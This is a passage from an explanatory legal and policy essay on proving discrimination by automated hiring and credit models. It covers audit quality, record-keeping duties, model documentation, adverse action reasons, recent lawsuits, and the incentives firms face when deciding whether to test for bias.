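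A safe harbour for any employer that commissions an audit would encourage employers to buy the weakest one available. HUD's abandoned neutral-expert defence had a similar flaw, because one favourable analysis could have defeated a claim. It makes more sense to base credit for testing on how good the test was and what the organisation did next.

California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace* quotes the key sentence, which mentions the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing, its results and the employer's response to them. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues at Littler, a firm that represents employers, describe the regulations as requiring anti-bias testing. The quoted sentence doesn't require it, and it doesn't make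 a good test a complete defence.

Suppose three Californian employers use the same screening model for warehouse jobs, and its impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.72. The first commissions an audit, reads the result and changes nothing. The second finds that a question about gaps in employment causes most of the disparity, removes it, tests again and gets 0.90. The third never tests. Either of the first two would meet New York City's audit requirement by publishing its results there. In California, testing should help the second employer's defence but hurt the first's. The third employer's ignorance protects it much less than it would under a test that requires intent, because a claimant can use the lack of testing as evidence.

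This answers most of the objection without discouraging tests, but two problems remain. The sentence doesn't specify how much weight a court should give an audit, so a judge or jury could still be too impressed by a famous auditor. Employers may also test in private and reveal only the good results. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, and Workday has already kept bias-testing data confidential on that ground. An employer that relies on a test in court will usually have to disclose it, but the claimant may never learn about the employer's other tests.

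The Californian rules also require employers to keep relevant records, including data from automated decision systems, for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). New York's rule only requires employers to keep the summary online for six months after they last use the tool. A claimant can quote the auditor's ratios from the summary, but needs the records to check them or recalculate them for one job.

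### A checklist for reading an audit report

1. Match the tool, version and dates to the decision in dispute. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they read.
2. Look for the results for that employer and that job. If the report has only pooled figures, the ratio for the job could be much lower.
3. Count the people with missing data and recalculate the ratio with the formula above. If it falls below 0.80 on a plausible assumption, the audit hasn't settled the question.
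4. Check where the auditor drew the line between success and failure, and whether the employer draws it in the same place.
5. Note which groups are absent. Age and disability usually are, as are small racial groups.
6. See whether the auditor tested the tool's accuracy for this job, and whether anyone looked for a less discriminatory model.
7. Read the limitations before the verdict, then compare both with what the company said in public.
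8. Ask how many audits the organisation commissioned, and for copies of any it didn't publish.
9. Find out what the organisation changed because of the results, and whether anyone tested the model again afterwards.

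## Keeping records and giving reasons that can be checked

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a model can make discrimination easier to see, whereas the laundering argument assumes that it makes it harder. A manager who rejects a candidate may lie about the reason, or may not know it. They cite an eye-tracking study in which recruiters spent an average of six seconds on each CV. Nobody can rerun a recruiter's judgement in the way that Joe Collier could rerun the program at St George's.

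They admit that reading a model's code won't reveal what it will do. An investigator has to run the model and look at how the developer built it, and they suggest several ways to do this:

- Retrain the model from the developer's own target, inputs and records. If the new version is much more accurate, the developer either did poor work or tampered with the original.
- Train it on invented records in which Black employees outperform white ones. If the result still prefers white applicants, the training procedure is probably at fault.
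- Compare the target with the firm's other paperwork. An employer that trained its model to predict punctuality may say that it values punctuality most, but that is hard to believe if years of performance reviews barely mention it.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say the argument depends on firms storing every component of the model, including the training data, and letting others examine and experiment with it. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

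The argument that models make better proof of discrimination possible has held up well when investigators have had access to a model's data and design. Such access allowed Obermeyer and colleagues to trace a racial gap to the choice to have the model predict cost. So far, few claimants have been able to get that access, as Houston's teachers and the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* found.

The argument also suits some systems better than others. Kleinberg and colleagues were describing a fixed model that a firm trains to predict one outcome, and they acknowledged that some systems are retrained too often for anyone to store a snapshot. The argument fits a language model that rates CVs even less well. The supplier usually keeps the training data private, and the employer's prompt largely takes the place of a target variable. An investigator can still change the name on a CV and run the model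 again, but can't retrain the model to see what went wrong.

Storing the data behind one credit model costs money, but it is a modest task compared with the record-keeping Congress required in the swaps market. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made firms record every transaction in that $400 trillion market.

### A file for one disputed refusal

Suppose a lender in New Jersey refuses Dana Cole, who is Black, a car loan on 12 May. The model put her chance of default at 10.4%, and the cut-off was 10%. Under state law she can challenge the model without proving intent. This is what a good file could show:

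| Record | What it would prove here | What its absence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and target | The lender chose to predict default within two years, because defaults cost it money | It may have thought of the reason after the complaint |
| Data sources | The model learned from 80,000 loans made between 2019 and 2023 | Nobody checked whether old borrowers resembled new applicants |
| Inputs considered and rejected | The lender dropped postcode, which widened the racial gap and added little accuracy, but kept time in current job | It may never have thought about proxies |
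| Versions | Version 3.2 scored Cole, and gives 10.4% again when someone reruns it | Any later test may be of a different model |
| Test results by group | In February the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.71 | The lender didn't look, or doesn't want to say |
| Alternatives examined | A version that counted rent payments was as accurate and had a ratio of 0.82; the lender rejected it because the data cost $2 per applicant | The lender can't say that nothing better was available |
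| Cut-off decisions, with names and dates | The head of credit lowered the cut-off from 12% to 10% on 2 April | The lender may be hiding a human choice behind the model |
| Overrides | Staff approved 8% of the white applicants whom the model had narrowly refused, and 2% of the Black ones | Nobody can tell whether staff reviewed refusals or treated people alike |

These records help the lender because its target was sensible, it removed a likely proxy, and anyone can reproduce Cole's score. But the lender would struggle to explain why saving $2 per applicant justified the wider gap, and it can't blame the model for its staff's overrides. It also can't say that the model made the decision alone, because Cole would have got the loan under the cut-off that applied six weeks earlier.

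The date of a record matters because people can write a convincing reason once they know what the complaint is. A note from March about the rent data is much better evidence than a statement the lender's lawyers drafted in August.

A missing record is harder to interpret. A small lender may never have written anything down, but a bank that documents every other model has more to explain. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the firm had a duty to preserve them for the lawsuit and destroyed them so that the other side couldn't use them. That rule doesn't help a claimant if nobody made the record. European law is more generous here. Under *Danfoss*, an employer with a totally opaque pay system may have to prove that it doesn't discriminate.

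The deployer also has to keep the file until any dispute is over. Federal credit rules generally require lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and from January 2027 Colorado will require records to be kept for three years. For a language model, the file should include the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the documents it was given and its output. If the supplier plans to retire that version, the deployer should run its tests before the version becomes unavailable.

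### Documents that developers and banks already write

Developers were writing some of this down before any law required it. In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for datasets, an idea borrowed from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their performance and use. A datasheet records why someone collected the data, who is in it, how they gathered and cleaned it, and what it is unsuitable for. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with "model cards", short documents that give a model's intended use and its performance for different groups.

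Both are useful for the early rows of the table. If a developer states in a model card that it tested a hiring model only on recent graduates, an employer that used the model on people in their fifties had been warned. But a model card describes a model in general, so it can't show which cut-off an employer chose or whether anyone read a particular application. Developers also leave things out. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and often skipped the sections on limitations and evaluation.

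The EU's AI Act will require documents of this kind for high-risk systems, from December 2027 in hiring and credit. Developers will have to describe the system's purpose, design choices and training data, as well as its accuracy for the groups it is meant for. They will have to keep this documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically. Developers and deployers generally have to keep those logs for at least six months, which is short when a discrimination case can take years. The documentation is for regulators, so a rejected applicant has no general right to read it.

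American guidance on how banks should document their models has become less demanding. From 2011, guidance known as SR 11-7 told banks to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. The three main federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the paragraph on documentation is two sentences long. Elsewhere, the guidance describes recording the main design choices as part of checking a model, and it advises banks to understand the models they buy even when the vendor withholds the code. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

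Even a bank that follows the guidance closely may have little to show Dana Cole. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank may not notice any loss from a model that turns away reliable Black borrowers. The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

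In November the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. It mainly covers generative systems and agents, including their use in credit decisions, and "Documentation & Auditability" is one of its sixteen components. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks.

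Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions to ask and documents to request. Banks have a reason to keep records that examiners may ask for, even if applicants never see them.

### Reasons owed to the person refused

Most people who are turned down never see the file, but they may be entitled to a reason. Under ECOA, an American lender that rejects an applicant must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them.

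In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders had to give the reasons for a decision even if their models were too complicated for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* page records, but the duty to give reasons survived because it comes from ECOA itself. The official commentary on the ECOA regulation, quoted by CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, also requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if an applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness.

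A second CFPB circular, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the standard checklist of reasons that many lenders use. Ticking a box is enough only if the reason is specific and was one of the main ones. If a lender uses a model and refuses someone because of where they shop, it can't tick "insufficient income" just because that is the nearest option. The CFPB does not appear to have withdrawn this circular. The National Consumer Law Center's online library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn, but its entry for the 2023 circular has no such note.

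A stated reason gives the applicant something to check. If it is false, that can greatly help a claimant who has to prove intent. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination partly from proof that the employer's explanation was untrue. But a true reason may still be unlawful. "Too short a time in current job" could be why the model refused Dana Cole, and also why it refuses so many other Black applicants.

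#### The Eightfold lawsuit

American employers don't generally have to explain a rejection. An exception is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies to anyone, including employers and landlords, who rejects a person on the basis of a "consumer report". An employer normally has to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can dispute mistakes in it.

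Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to large companies, to try to bring hiring scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains their theory that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that Eightfold compiled personal data without the required disclosures or consent, and labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone read their applications. Bloomberg Government's *AI hiring tools violate federal law* adds the allegation that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers.

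In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It says that it is not a consumer reporting agency and that its software analyses information people provide, for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). This argument is reasonable if the software only compares a CV with a job posting, but much weaker if Eightfold also gathered information from elsewhere, because the Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The theory was still untested on 1 October, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

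Kistler and Bhaumik can win without proving discrimination, but a win could help people who allege it. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case against it. An applicant with a copy of their score could answer that point immediately, although one score can't show how the software treats older applicants as a group.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was in fact good. She asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about its logic.

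On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an explanation of an automated decision must allow the person affected to understand and challenge it (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied to the customer's data, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a page of formulas would not, because few people could understand it.

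The company can't refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. This seems a sensible compromise, and American courts can do something similar with protective orders once a lawsuit has begun. The European right has the advantage that a customer can use it before suing. But it covers only the customer's own data, so a woman who learns why she was refused still won't know whether the model refuses women more often than men.

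### Testing the reason

An explanation produced after a decision can be wrong about how the model reached it. A lender that relies on such an explanation should therefore supply evidence that the stated reason affected the score.

To check the reason it gave Dana Cole, the lender needs the version of the model that scored her and the exact inputs it used. Suppose the lender wrote in her notice that it refused her because she had been in her current job for only eight months. The lender changes that to three years, leaves everything else alone, and her predicted risk falls from 10.4% to 9.1%. With that risk she would have got the loan, so the reason seems to be a real one. Three years is a plausible figure for her, but thirty would not be if she were 40, and a prediction for an impossible applicant proves little.

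One case could be luck, so the lender should repeat the test on other people who received the same reason. If the change reverses 820 of 1,000 refusals, while changing another input chosen at random reverses 150, the explanations are probably informative. If the two figures were about the same, the stated reasons would be no more informative than reasons chosen at random. The lender should also compare the figures by race and sex, in case its explanations are less reliable for some groups, and keep the results with the notices.

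### The incentive not to test

A firm that tests its model may create the best evidence against itself. In an invented example, a lender thinks there is a 20% chance its model has an unlawful racial gap. A successful claim would cost the lender $10 million, or $4 million if it finds the gap now and fixes it. The test costs $50,000 and the repair costs $400,000.

If the lender doesn't test, a claimant with few records has perhaps a 10% chance of proving the gap. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000. If the lender tests and the claimant gets the results, that chance rises to 40%. The expected cost is then $50,000 + 0.2 × ($400,000 + 0.4 × $4 million), or $450,000, so a lender that cares only about money won't test.

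| What the claimant can get | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Any test results, but few other records | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Few records, and no test results because they are privileged | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| Full records of applications, scores and decisions | $800,000 | $450,000 |

In the last row, the claimant has a 40% chance of proving the gap whether or not the lender tests, because an expert can calculate it from the records. Testing is now the cheaper choice. The sums leave out the value of a good result, which the lender could use in its defence, and different numbers could change which choice is cheaper. On these figures, though, making firms keep records may do more to encourage testing than promising to keep the tests secret.

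Many lawyers would rather keep the tests under legal privilege, as Workday did. Privilege makes it safer to look for problems, but also safer to ignore any that are found. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a claimant can still recalculate the results if the application records exist and someone is required to produce them.

ECOA and the Fair Housing Act contain a narrower privilege for lenders that test themselves. It applies only if the lender takes corrective action when a test shows that the lender has probably broken the law. The test must also produce information that the lender's files don't already contain, as when the lender sends people posing as borrowers into its branches. Recalculating approval rates from old applications doesn't count, which excludes much of the testing that a model needs.

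A safe harbour protects the firm from liability, whereas privilege only keeps the test results out of court. Texas's AI law gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing. But the law forbids only intentional discrimination, so this defence would rarely help a company accused of discrimination, because its testing would have to reveal that it had meant to discriminate.

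A better arrangement would require firms to keep the raw records. It would also extend the lenders' privilege to tests of models, on the same condition that the firm fixes any problems it finds. A firm that cites a favourable test in court should lose the privilege, as lenders already do under ECOA, so that it can't run ten tests and show the judge only the best one.
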